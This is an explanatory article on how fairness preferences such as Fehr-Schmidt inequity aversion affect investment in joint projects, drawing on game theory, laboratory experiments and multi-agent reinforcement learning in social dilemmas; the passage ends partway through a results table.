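# Fairness preferences and cooperative investment in learning agents

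## Why do self-interested agents underinvest in joint projects?

In a joint project, each party pays for its own investment, and the parties then share the returns or bargain over them. Examples include two firms developing a product together and farmers maintaining a common irrigation channel. Economic theory predicts that parties who care only about their own earnings will invest too little in such projects, even when all of them would end up richer if all invested more. Many people also dislike unequal outcomes, a preference economists call inequity aversion, and researchers have built this preference into artificial agents that learn by trial and error. To tell whether it raises investment, we first need to know how much purely self-interested agents would invest.

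In this literature, a selfish agent values only its own material payoff, which is its earnings minus its costs. Investment is efficient when it maximises total returns minus total costs. Selfish agents invest less than this for two reasons. The first is free-riding, where a party can share in the returns on others' investments without contributing. The second is the hold-up problem, where a party invests little because it expects its partner to take the gains once the cost is sunk (spent and unrecoverable).

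### Free-riding in a two-party project

*Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights* (Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment on a simple joint project. Parties A and B each choose an investment from 1 to 10. Every unit returns 22 to the pair and costs its investor 12, leaving the pair 10 better off. Their joint surplus is therefore largest when both invest 10, which returns 440 at a total cost of 240, for a surplus of 200.

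Now let the two split the returns equally. If A invests *a* and B invests *b*, A earns

$$11(a+b) - 12a = 11b - a.$$

A's own investment has a minus sign in this expression because each unit A adds costs A 12 and returns 11, a loss of one point. B gains 11 from the same unit. A therefore earns most by investing 1, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both invest 1, the surplus drops to 20. The table gives the payoffs when each party considers only the two extremes, with A's payoff first.

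| | B invests 10 | B invests 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests 10** | 100, 100 | 1, 109 |
| **A invests 1** | 109, 1 | 10, 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, investing 1) whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player that cuts its investment from 10 to 1 gains only 9 points, while its partner loses 99.

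Ownership changes the incentives. If A owns the project outright and hires B at a fixed wage, A keeps the full 22 from each unit and invests 10. B's wage does not depend on B's investment, so B invests 1. The surplus is 110, which is more than 20 but well short of 200. The wage moves money from A to B but does not affect how much either invests.

Suppose pay can depend only on total output, because nobody can prove who invested what. Then no rule that always pays out exactly what the project produced can deter both A and B from cutting back. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed free-riding among partners who divide their whole output among themselves. Border's (2004) lecture notes on his argument, *Moral hazard in teams*, give a proof that applies to the example almost word for word. To deter A from dropping from 10 to 9, A's pay must fall by at least 12 when output falls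 by 22. But output would fall by the same 22 if B cut back instead, so B's pay must also fall by at least 12. Total pay would then have to fall by at least 24, but there is only 22 less to distribute.

Equal sharing narrowly fails in the example, and it would be enough if each unit of effort returned 24 or more to the pair. The general theorem, however, assumes that effort becomes more costly or less productive as it rises, so that at the efficient point the last unit returns exactly what it costs. Each partner would then need the whole return from their last unit to justify its cost, and no sharing rule can give that to both.

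Partners can avoid underinvestment if they are willing to leave some money undistributed. For example, each party could receive 200 when output reaches 440 and nothing otherwise. If B invests 10, A then earns 80 by also investing 10 and loses at least 12 by investing less. However, someone must be able to withhold the money, and Holmstrom saw this as a role for an outside principal who administers the scheme. Underinvestment also remains possible under the scheme. If A expects B to invest 1, A cannot reach the target and will invest 1 as well.

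Larger groups usually make things worse. In the public goods game, the many-player version of the dilemma, *n* players contribute to a pot, which the rules multiply by a factor *r* and divide equally. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give player *i*'s payoff as

$$\Pi_i = \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j - a_i,$$

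where $a_j$ is player *j*'s contribution. A selfish player contributes nothing whenever *r/n* is below 1. In the two-party project *r* is 22/12 and *r/n* about 0.92. With ten parties and the same *r* it would be about 0.18, so each unit contributed would lose its investor most of its cost.

### Hold-up, and how to solve a game backwards

Hold-up arises when the parties settle how to split the returns after the investment is made, whereas in free-riding they know the split from the start. Watson and Wignall trace the first descriptions of hold-up to Klein, Crawford and Alchian and to Williamson in the 1970s, and the formal analysis to Grout, to Grossman and Hart, and to Hart and Moore in the 1980s. *The Hold-Up Problem, Innovations, and Limited Liability* (Schmitz, 2012) describes the standard case, in which one party can invest today to raise the surplus that the two parties can generate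 tomorrow. The investment is worthless outside their relationship, and they can negotiate a contract only once its cost is sunk.

Suppose a supplier can retool its factory for one buyer at a cost of 60. It could then make parts worth 100 to that buyer and nothing to anyone else, so retooling would create a surplus of 40. After the supplier retools, the buyer names a price in whole units, and the supplier accepts or refuses.

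The way to predict the outcome is to begin at the end:

1. At the last move the supplier has already spent the 60. Refusing leaves it at −60, and accepting a price of 1 leaves it at −59. It accepts any positive price.
2. The buyer, knowing this, has no reason to offer more than 1.
3. The supplier, looking ahead to a price of 1, compares a loss of 59 with the zero it gets from doing nothing. It does not retool.

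The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that from every point in the game onwards, each party's strategy is its best reply to the other's. A strategy here is a full plan, with a choice for every situation that could arise, including those that never do.

Subgame perfection requires each agent's plan to be a best reply at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats. For example, the supplier might plan to retool and refuse any price below 70, while the buyer plans to offer 70. Neither can gain by changing its plan alone (the supplier nets 10, the buyer 30), so the plans form a Nash equilibrium, the weaker and more familiar notion. But if the buyer actually offered 50, a selfish supplier would lose 50 by refusing, so it would not carry out its threat. The same backward reasoning applies to the two-party project when B invests first and A sees B's choice, as in the experiment.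 A's best reply is to invest 1 whatever B has done, so B cannot get A to invest more by going first, and B invests 1 too.

The severity of hold-up depends on bargaining power, which Schmitz represents as the probability that the investing party, rather than its partner, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the invented example, a supplier that is certain to make the offer takes the whole 100 and invests efficiently. To cover its costs of 60, it needs to make the offer at least about 60 per cent of the time. An even split of the 100 leaves it 10 short, so the project fails even though it is worth 40 to the pair.

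Self-interested agents do not always underinvest in joint projects. Schmitz's main result is about an inventor who must put in further, unobservable effort after the innovation and has no wealth from which to pay a penalty. The customer therefore has to leave the inventor a reward to secure that effort. Because the reward is larger for innovations that cost more to develop, even an inventor with no bargaining power can invest too much. Underinvestment occurs when the investor pays the full cost of an extra unit of investment and receives too little of its return.

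### What changes when agents learn

The supplier in the invented case knows the rules and what the buyer wants, and works out what the buyer will do. A reinforcement learner doesn't need this knowledge or reasoning. It is a program that tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Zheng and colleagues list four elements of reinforcement learning: the policy, which is the learner's rule for choosing actions; the reward; a value function, which estimates long-run returns; and the environment, which is everything the learner interacts with.

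Q-learning is a common version. The learner keeps a table of values *Q(s, a)*, each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally it picks one at random to explore. After each step it revises the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\text{reward} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

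The learning rate *η* sets how much weight new experience gets relative to old, the discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count, and *s′* is the next situation. If *η* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0, a learner that values an investment of 5 at 40 points and then receives 50 points for it raises its estimate to 41.

When two such learners, with no memory of earlier rounds, enter the equal-sharing project, both choose at random at first, and the average investment is 5.5. Each learner's reward is 11*b* − *a*, where *a* is its own investment and *b* is its partner's, so investing 10 earns about 50.5 on average and investing 1 earns about 59.5. Both learners therefore drift towards investing 1, and their rewards fall to 10. Neither can tell from its experience that its own behaviour contributed to the decline, because each unit it cut from its investment raised its own reward by one point. Its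 reward fell because its partner also cut investment, which looks to the learner like a worsening environment.

Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained independent learners, which treat each other as part of the environment and do not reason about how the others learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that conventionally trained agents kept defecting in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same players meet repeatedly. Agents that modelled how their own actions would change the opponent's learning learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and defecting only after the other player defects.

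Selfish learners can still reach cooperation without such foresight. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents playing the iterated game. Each agent has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates and another of cooperating after its partner defects. The difference between the two is the agent's degree of reciprocity. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. If the partner's degree of reciprocity is *r*, an extra act of cooperation loses the agent *c* and brings back *br*, so a learner that climbs its own payoff gradient cooperates more when *r* exceeds *c/b* and less when *r* is below it.

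When strategies start out random, average reciprocity is zero and every agent quickly becomes unforgiving. If all agents learned at the same rate, the population went on to permanent defection. If learning rates varied, the slow learners still had high reciprocity when forgiveness had vanished, and the population recovered to a generous form of tit-for-tat with nearly optimal payoffs. These simulations set the cost of cooperating at half its benefit. In the two-party project the ratio is one to eleven, a much weaker dilemma, so a collapse there is less certain once agents can react to each other's past moves. Without memory, *r* is zero and the reasoning from the previous example fully applies.

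Zheng and colleagues report a compatible result for pairs of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. They found that cooperation is high when learners give weight to past experience and future reward, and that defection takes over when learners neglect these. Selfish learning therefore does not always lead to mutual underinvestment, but it tends to when agents are short-sighted or cannot respond to what their partners did.

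### Sequential social dilemmas

Choosing a number from 1 to 10 greatly simplifies investing. A real investment takes many steps, and the investor has to learn both whether to invest and how. Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to capture this. These are games played over many steps in which selfish policies benefit the individual but harm the group.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition to any number of players. Each player must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than when they cooperate while the others defect. There must also be greed (defecting yields more when enough others cooperate), fear (defecting yields more when few others cooperate), or both. The table above has both greed (defecting yields 109 rather than 100) and fear (defecting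 yields 10 rather than 1).

Cleanup, a game that Hughes and colleagues built, is the closest match to a joint project. Five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in an aquifer and slows the growth of apples, which stops completely once the waste passes a critical level. Each episode begins just past that level. An agent can leave the orchard to clean, but it gives up time it could have spent collecting apples, and the new apples go to whichever agents are in the orchard.

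Unlike reasoning players, learners must discover coordinated behaviour as a group and link a choice made now to consequences that arrive much later. Researchers call this second difficulty temporal credit assignment.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a standard algorithm in nine such environments. In their version of Cleanup, agents rewarded only for their own apples reached a mean return of 0. Agents that all received the group's reward reached 970, and agents that counted a co-player's reward at half the value of their own reached 1,780. The agents with shared rewards faced the same polluted river and learned to clean it, so the incentive, and not just a failure to discover that cleaning is useful, must account for much of the difference. The gap was narrower in Coop Mining, where agents can dig iron alone or gold together. Selfish learners there earned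 446, compared with 726 under a common reward.

Selfish agents' behaviour depends on their setting as well as their motive. In Gathering, a two-player game from Leibo and colleagues, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. Selfish learners stayed fairly peaceful when apples were plentiful but became aggressive when apples were scarce. Agents that gave the future more weight attacked more readily, since removing a rival brings a benefit only later. This contrasts with the finding that a long horizon favours cooperation among Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Patience seems to help whichever strategy has the delayed reward, which in some games is the hostile one.

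### Material payoff and efficiency

Material payoff, which is what an agent earns before any fairness term, provides a common measure for comparing people, equations and learning programs. It is money for the subjects in Fehr and colleagues' experiment and apples for an agent in Cleanup. Subjective reward, which a learning agent trains on, is the material payoff plus any fairness term. A selfish agent has no fairness term, so its subjective reward equals its material payoff.

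Efficiency is the group's total material payoff after costs, preferably expressed as a share of the best attainable total. In the two-party project, equal sharing between selfish parties achieves 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent, and sole ownership achieves 55 per cent. For learning agents, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) defines a corresponding measure, the sum of all agents' rewards over an episode divided by the episode's length. Costs usually enter this sum through time, since an agent collects no apples during a step it spends cleaning.

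The calculation has to leave out the fairness term, because an agent that dislikes inequality can raise its subjective reward by closing the gap between itself and its partner, even if the pair earns no more. The same 2017 work therefore measures equality separately, using the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. By that measure, the selfish outcome of the two-party project, with 10 points each, is as good as the efficient one, with 100 points each.

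## What does the Fehr-Schmidt model predict about investment?

A dislike of inequality does not automatically favour investment, because the parties to the two-party project are as equal when both invest 1 as when both invest 10. The effect of fairness depends on how much of its own payoff a party would give up to close a gap, and on whether it minds being behind more than being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, use two numbers per person to describe the dislike of being behind and of being ahead. They wanted to explain why people share quite evenly in some experiments and behave selfishly in others.

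### The utility function

A player's utility in the model is its material payoff minus a penalty for any gap between its payoff and the other player's. For two players *i* and *j*, who earn $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \beta_i \max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\}.$$

The first penalty applies when *i* is behind. Its weight, *α*, measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, sometimes called envy. The second applies when *i* is ahead, and its weight, *β*, measures advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. A selfish player has *α* = *β* = 0.

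For example, if A invests 1 and B invests 10, A earns 109 and B earns 1. With a *β* of 0.25, A's utility is 109 − 0.25 × 108 = 82, which is less than the 100 it would get by matching B. With an *α* of 0.5, B's utility is 1 − 0.5 × 108 = −53.

In a group of *n* players, *i* compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\}.$$

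Dividing by *n* − 1 stops inequality from outweighing money just because the group is large. Gaps between other players' payoffs do not affect *i*'s utility. In this formula, the fair outcome is equal payoffs for everyone in the game. That is a reasonable assumption in a laboratory, where anonymous subjects get their roles at random, but Fehr and Schmidt accept that people elsewhere may compare themselves with a narrower group.

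They require that $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$ and $0 \le \beta_i < 1$, for these reasons:

- **β is at most α** because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman had found this when they asked subjects to rank different divisions of money.
- **β is not negative**, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist, but argue that they hardly affect the outcome of the games in question. In a public goods game, for instance, a player without guilt already contributes nothing.
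- **β is below 1** because a player with a *β* of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead by a dollar, which they find implausible.

Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on *α*. A player who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + *α*)/*α* dollars. This minimum is two dollars when *α* is 1 and 1.25 dollars when *α* is 4. Some people seem willing to give up a dollar even when the player who is ahead loses only 1.25.

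Handing a dollar to a poorer partner narrows the gap by two dollars, so a player gives money away only if its guilt parameter, *β*, is above 0.5. A player can be willing to invest in a joint project with a much lower *β*.

### Equal sharing

Under equal sharing, A earns 11*b* − *a* and B earns 11*a* − *b*, so A is ahead by 12(*b* − *a*). Whoever invests less is ahead by 12 points for each unit of difference in investment.

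Suppose B invests first and A responds, as in the experiment. While A has invested less than B, it loses one point by investing another unit but narrows its lead by 12, which adds 12*β* to its utility. If *β* is above 1/12, A therefore keeps investing until it has matched B. It stops there because investing another unit would leave it one point poorer and 12 points behind B. The threshold is low because B gains 11 points for each point A gives up.

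B's decision depends on how likely A is to respond in this way. If A matches, both parties earn 10*b*. If A is selfish and invests 1, B earns 11 − *b* and ends up 12(*b* − 1) behind. Let *q* be the probability that A will match. For a selfish B, each unit brings an expected gain of 10*q* − (1 − *q*), so B invests 10 whenever *q* exceeds 1/11. A B with some envy also counts the 12 points by which each unit could leave it further behind, and it invests only if

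$$q > \frac{1 + 12\alpha}{11 + 12\alpha}.$$

Fehr and colleagues derive the same condition in terms of the probability that the partner is selfish.

| B's *α* | Probability of a fair partner that B needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.83 |

So a selfish first mover is more willing to invest than a fair-minded one, which Fehr and colleagues call surprising. Both would lose the same amount of money to a selfish partner, but the fair-minded one would also suffer from being behind. Guilt about being ahead makes no difference, because A never invests more than B, the first mover, so B is never ahead.

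If B is certain that A will match its investment, B invests 10 whatever its own preferences, and the project is efficient. This result depends on B moving first. If the two parties choose simultaneously and each has a *β* above 1/12, every pair of equal investments is an equilibrium, including the pair in which both invest 1, so fairness makes full investment possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the simultaneous game, if B is known to be selfish, both parties invest 1, whereas a selfish B who moves first has good reason to invest 10.

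### Sole ownership and hold-up

Investment by both agents requires stronger fairness preferences under sole ownership. Suppose A owns the project and pays B a fixed wage *w*. A invests 10 even if it is fair-minded, because each unit earns it 10 points, which outweighs the guilt of being 10 points further ahead when *β* is below 1. Each unit B invests lowers B's payoff by 12 points and raises A's by 22, which narrows the gap by 34 points if B is ahead. B will therefore invest more than the minimum only if it is ahead and its *β* is above 12/34, or about 0.35.

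B is ahead only if its wage is generous. Fehr and colleagues calculate that a fair B invests more than 1 only at wages above 67, and invests 10 only at a wage of 220, which leaves both parties with 100. They assume throughout that fair players have a *β* above 0.5, but the lower thresholds of 1/12 and 0.35 follow from their payoffs. A selfish B would accept the 220, invest 1 and keep 208, and A would lose 98.

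A selfish owner would have to be about 83 per cent sure that B is fair before it offered a wage of 220. It could instead offer 56, the lowest wage that a fair-minded B with an *α* of 2 accepts, and earn 66 for certain. Offering 220 earns it 34 more than offering 56 would if B is fair, and 164 less if B is selfish. Under equal sharing, by contrast, a selfish first mover who invests 10 rather than 1 could gain 90 points and risks only 9.

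The same function applies to the supplier in the hold-up example, which spends 60 on retooling before the buyer names a price for parts worth 100. An envious supplier can credibly refuse a low price, but it will accept any price of at least 100*α*/(1 + 2*α*), which is below 50 for every *α*. A selfish buyer can therefore always get the parts for less than the 60 the supplier spent, so a supplier that foresees this does not retool, however envious it is.

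The buyer's guilt encourages investment more effectively. A buyer with a *β* above 0.5 pays 80, which leaves each party with a profit of 20. A selfish supplier would lose 59 to a selfish buyer, so it retools only if it thinks the buyer is more than about 75 per cent likely to be fair. This assumes that the buyer subtracts the supplier's cost of 60 when judging what is fair. If the buyer thinks fairness means splitting the 100 evenly, the supplier loses 10 and a preference for equality prevents the investment.

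### Larger groups

For groups, Fehr and Schmidt analyse the public goods game. Player *i* contributes $g_i$ from an endowment of *y*, and each unit contributed pays *m*, the *r/n* of the earlier formula, to every member of the group. The value of *m* lies between 1/*n* and 1, and all players choose at once. The predictions are:

1. A player with $m + \beta_i < 1$ contributes nothing, whatever the others do.
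2. Let *k* be the number of such players. If $k/(n-1) > m/2$, nobody contributes in the only equilibrium.
3. If $k/(n-1) < (m + \beta_j - 1)/(\alpha_j + \beta_j)$ for every player *j* with $m + \beta_j > 1$, there are also equilibria with positive contributions. In these the *k* players give nothing, and all the others give the same amount, which can be anything up to *y*.

Contributing one unit returns *m* to the contributor and reduces its guilt by at most *β*. If *m* + *β* is less than 1, a player is better off keeping the unit. Players with *β* above 1 − *m* are willing to contribute alongside others, but each free-rider gives them a reason to stop. By giving one unit less, a contributor saves 1 − *m* and narrows its gap with the free-riders, though it also moves ahead of its fellow contributors. The more envious the contributors are, the fewer free-riders they will tolerate.

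Experiments often use four players and an *m* of 0.5. One player without enough guilt then makes *k*/(*n* − 1) equal to 1/3, which is above *m*/2 (1/4), so all contributions fall to zero even if the other three players care a great deal about equality. In a group of ten with the same *m*, three such players are enough.

In the two-party project, *m* is 11/12, so $m + \beta > 1$ again gives a threshold of 1/12. With only two players, one free-rider always stops investment when both choose at once.

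### What costly punishment changes

The game with punishment adds a second stage, in which the players see what everyone contributed and can pay to punish each other. Lowering someone's payoff by 1 costs the punisher *c*, which is between 0 and 1. Selfish players never pay for this, so if everyone is selfish, the threat of punishment is not credible and contributions remain at zero.

Fehr and Schmidt show that a few fair-minded players can change this. They call a player a "conditionally cooperative enforcer" if $m + \beta_i \ge 1$ and

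$$c < \frac{\alpha_i}{(n-1)(1+\alpha_i) - (n'-1)(\alpha_i + \beta_i)},$$

where *n′* is the number of enforcers in the group. Even if all the other players are completely selfish, there is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same amount *g*, for any *g* up to the full endowment. If a selfish player contributes less, each enforcer reduces its payoff by $(g - g_i)/(n' - c)$, which is just enough to bring it down to the enforcers' own level.

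Suppose there is one enforcer and *c* is 0.2. If a free-rider holds back 10 units, the enforcer reduces the free-rider's payoff by 12.5 and loses 2.5 itself. The free-rider has saved 10 and lost 12.5, so it is also 2.5 worse off than if it had contributed, even before counting its share of the loss from the smaller pot. In a group of four, one enforcer is enough to deter free-riding if its *α* is at least 1.5.

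Envy therefore reduces cooperation in the game without punishment, because fair-minded players stop contributing when others free-ride, but supports it in the game with punishment by making their threats to punish credible. The *α* required for a credible threat falls as the number of enforcers rises.

The model has more than one equilibrium, since *g* can also be zero. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contributions because that outcome is both symmetric and efficient, which is plausible but not implied by the model. They also expect cooperation to be harder when some players value the public good more than others, because equal contributions then produce unequal payoffs. If the asymmetry is large enough, they predict that neither a high *m* nor punishment will sustain cooperation.

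### How many people are fair?

These predictions depend on how common each type is. Fehr and Schmidt estimated this from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share *s* of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder with envy *α* accepts *s* only if it is at least *α*/(1 + 2*α*). Proposers with a *β* above 0.5 offer half. The others offer less, weighing the money they would keep against the risk of refusal. Fehr and Schmidt assumed the following distribution.

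| Weight | Value | Share of people | Behaviour in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* | 0 | 30% | accepts any positive offer |
| *α* | 0.5 | 30% | refuses less than 1/4 |
| *α* | 1 | 30% | refuses less than 1/3 |
| *α* | 4 | 10% | refuses less than 4/9 |
| *β* | 0 | 30% | offers 1/3 |
| *β* | 0.25 | 30% | offers 4/9 |
| *β* | 0.6 | 40% | offers 1/2 |

Fehr and Schmidt then compared the distribution with results from four other games, two of which were markets. When several proposers compete, the model predicts that the responder gets everything, regardless of anyone's preferences. When five responders compete, one with an *α* of 0 is enough to drive the price to zero, and a group of five has an 83 per cent chance of including at least one. Both predictions were roughly right.

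In the ordinary public goods game with four players and an *m* of 0.5, players contribute only if all four have a *β* above 0.5. The probability of this is 0.4⁴, or 2.56 per cent, so nearly everyone should free-ride. In the final round, 73 per cent of subjects did. When players can punish each other, Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61.1 per cent of groups contain the enforcers needed for cooperation. In the only experiment they could compare this with, about 80 per cent of subjects contributed everything.

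The model does worse in the dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. It predicts gifts of either nothing or half, but in one experiment about 60 per cent of subjects gave something in between. This error comes from the model's linear penalties, which also imply that A will either match B's investment exactly or invest 1. If utility instead falls faster as the lead grows, the model allows intermediate choices but becomes less convenient.

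For the two-party project, Fehr and colleagues used a simpler population, in which 60 per cent of people are selfish and 40 per cent are fair with an *α* of 2. A fair first mover invests 1, because it would need at least a 0.71 probability of a fair partner to invest more, and the probability is only 0.4. A selfish first mover invests 10, and fair second movers match the first mover's investment. The expected payoffs are 67.24 for A and 28.36 for B, a total surplus of 95.6 out of 200.

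Fehr and colleagues conclude that equal sharing is the most efficient arrangement in such a mixed population. On these numbers, that depends on which wage a selfish owner would offer. The owner expects 66 from offering either 12, which only selfish parties accept, or 56, which everyone accepts. The expected surplus is 66 with the lower wage and 110 with the higher one, so equal sharing is more efficient than the low-wage contract but less efficient than the high-wage one. A selfish A would choose equal sharing in either case, because it expects 69.4 from it.

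The low surplus comes largely from assuming that 60 per cent of people feel no guilt. In the 1999 distribution only 30 per cent feel none, and a *β* of 0.25 is more than enough for a second mover to match under equal sharing. If 70 per cent of second movers match, every first mover with an *α* of up to 1 invests 10, and only the most envious tenth hold back. The expected surplus is then about 158, which is well above what sole ownership produces and closer to what subjects in the experiment achieved. Modest guilt in the middle of the population therefore matters more for this project than strong guilt in a minority.

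### The dispute over the calibration

Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked objected to how Fehr and Schmidt had fitted the model to data. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the work on inequity aversion as a case study of why the field should raise its standards. Shaked had earlier circulated a pamphlet that made several charges. Fehr and Schmidt say that two of these have since been withdrawn, including one based on an error in Shaked's analysis, which a misprinted inequality sign in the public goods result may have helped cause. The remaining charge was that Fehr and Schmidt had not really calibrated the model on ultimatum games or used that calibration to explain the other four games.

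In their published reply, *On inequity aversion* (2010), Fehr and Schmidt maintained that the criticism was unsubstantiated. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also called the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed any of their factual claims, and that the data did not support Fehr and Schmidt's claims about the theory.

The 1999 calculations support part of the objection. Ultimatum offers show that some people have a *β* above 0.5, but not that it is 0.6. In the punishment experiment *m* was 0.4, so enforcers needed a *β* of at least 0.6, exactly the value that Fehr and Schmidt chose. If they had chosen 0.55, which fits the offers equally well, nobody would have qualified as an enforcer and the 61.1 per cent would have been zero.

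The figure also depends on how envy and guilt are combined in individuals. Refusals provide information about responders' envy, and offers about proposers' guilt, but neither shows whether the more envious people also feel more guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that the 40 per cent with the most envy also had the most guilt, and acknowledged that this was "not fully realistic".

The other results depend less on the assumed distribution. The prediction for competing proposers holds for any distribution, and the 2.56 per cent would be the same for any *β* above 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt had called the exercise a rough first test and suggested that a better one would run several games with the same subjects. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) later took this within-subject approach, noting that earlier tests had mostly compared different groups of people across games.

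### Rival models

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a player's utility depends only on how much each player ends up with. In an experiment by Sally Blount, responders rejected unequal offers more readily when the proposer had chosen them than when a random device had. Fehr and Schmidt concede that *α* is therefore not constant across these conditions. They suggest that *α* and *β* may partly reflect a wish to punish bad intentions and reward good ones.

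Other models represent intentions directly. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, survey them, though as the authors of a competing model they are not neutral judges. Matthew Rabin's model, from 1993, covers two players who move at once. A player is kind if it gives its partner more than the midpoint of the payoffs it could have given, and utility is

$$U_i = x_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i),$$

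where $f_i$ is *i*'s kindness to *j*, and $\tilde f_j$ is the kindness that *i* believes *j* is showing in return. Returning kindness raises utility, and so does returning hostility.

Suppose that A and B both invest 10. Each could have left the other with anything from 1 to 100 and chose 100, which counts as a kindness of 0.5. If A cut its investment to 1, it would gain nine points but lose half a unit of utility from kindness. Full investment is therefore an equilibrium only if nine points are worth less than half a unit, so it stops being one when the stakes are high enough. It is always an equilibrium for both to invest 1, because each then sees the other as hostile. Fehr and Schmidt's main complaints about the model include this sensitivity to the size of the payoffs and its tendency to produce both friendly and hostile equilibria.

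Armin Falk and Urs Fischbacher combine the two approaches. In their model, a player judges kindness by comparing its payoff with its partner's, and gives the comparison more weight if the partner could have acted differently. The three models predict different responses from A if someone forces B to invest 10. In Rabin's model, a forced investment is neither kind nor unkind, so A invests 1. An inequity-averse A with enough guilt still matches the investment. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, A has a reason to reciprocate, but a weaker one than if B had chosen to invest. Their model can therefore fit more of the evidence, but it is considerably harder to use.

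Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels developed a theory closer to the Fehr-Schmidt model, but in theirs people care about their share of the group's total income rather than about gaps between individuals. Very small departures from an equal share barely reduce a person's utility, so everyone is tempted to contribute slightly less than the others. According to Fehr and Schmidt, complete free-riding is then the only equilibrium of the public goods game without punishment. The theory also gives cooperators no reason to punish a free-rider rather than another cooperator.

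Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin replace the concern for equality with a concern for total welfare and for whoever is worst off:

$$U_i = (1-\gamma)\,x_i + \gamma\,\Bigl[\delta \min_j x_j + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\Bigr].$$

Here *γ* is the weight on social welfare, and *δ* is the part of that weight that goes to the worst-off player. In the two-party project, A loses one point and B gains 11 for each unit A invests. If *γ*(1 − *δ*) is above 1/11, A invests 10 even if B has invested only 1, whereas an inequity-averse A would also invest only 1. A player with these preferences does not mind being behind, so as first mover it invests 10 even if it is sure that its partner is selfish, whereas an envious player would hold back.

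A population with such preferences would invest more than an inequity-averse one, but free-riders could easily exploit it. Its members would not give up payoff to punish them, because punishment lowers total welfare. Charness and Rabin add a term that lets players care less about those who misbehave, or even wish to harm them, though Fehr and Schmidt consider this extended version too complicated to test. Real populations probably contain several of these types. When James Andreoni and John Miller had subjects divide money at varying rates of exchange, about 30 per cent equalised payoffs, 20 per cent maximised a weighted total, and almost half kept nearly everything.

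## Do people with fairness concerns invest more in joint projects?

Fehr and colleagues ran the two-party project with undergraduates at the University of Munich. Their eight sessions produced 940 pairings over ten rounds, which implies 188 subjects, half playing A and half playing B. Each had a new, anonymous partner every round and learned nothing about the partner's past behaviour, so nobody could build a reputation. A pair that invested fully earned €6 in a round.

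Every round began with a decision about ownership. B then chose an investment, and A saw it before investing. The three treatments differed only in the ownership stage:

- **Joint start.** A and B own the project together. A can leave it that way or offer to sell their half to B at a price. If B refuses the price, the round ends and both earn nothing.
- **Sole start.** A owns the project and can either hire B at a fixed wage or give B half. A refusal again leaves both with nothing.
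- **Control.** This is the joint start with one change: if B refuses to buy, the two carry on as joint owners.

Selfish players should choose sole ownership, which yields them a surplus of 110, over joint ownership, which yields 20. Most subjects chose joint ownership instead. When the pair started as joint owners, A kept that arrangement in 64 per cent of cases, and when A started as sole owner, A gave away half the project in 81 per cent of cases. In the control treatment, A tried to sell more often, in 56 per cent of cases, but B turned down two-thirds of these offers, and 82 per cent of pairs ended up with joint ownership.

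The table leaves out the rounds that ended in a refusal. Each unit invested adds 10 points to the joint surplus, which could reach 200.

| Treatment and final ownership | Pairings | B's average investment | A's average investment | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint start, shared | 300 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 144 |
| Joint start, sold to B | 118 | nearly 10 | 1.9 | 116 |
| Sole start, shared | 187 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 154 |
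| Sole start, A hires B | 38 | 1.3 | 10 | 113 |
| Control, shared without a sale offer | 106 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 131 |
| Control, shared after a refused sale | 90 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 102 |
| Control, sold to B | 44 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 107 |

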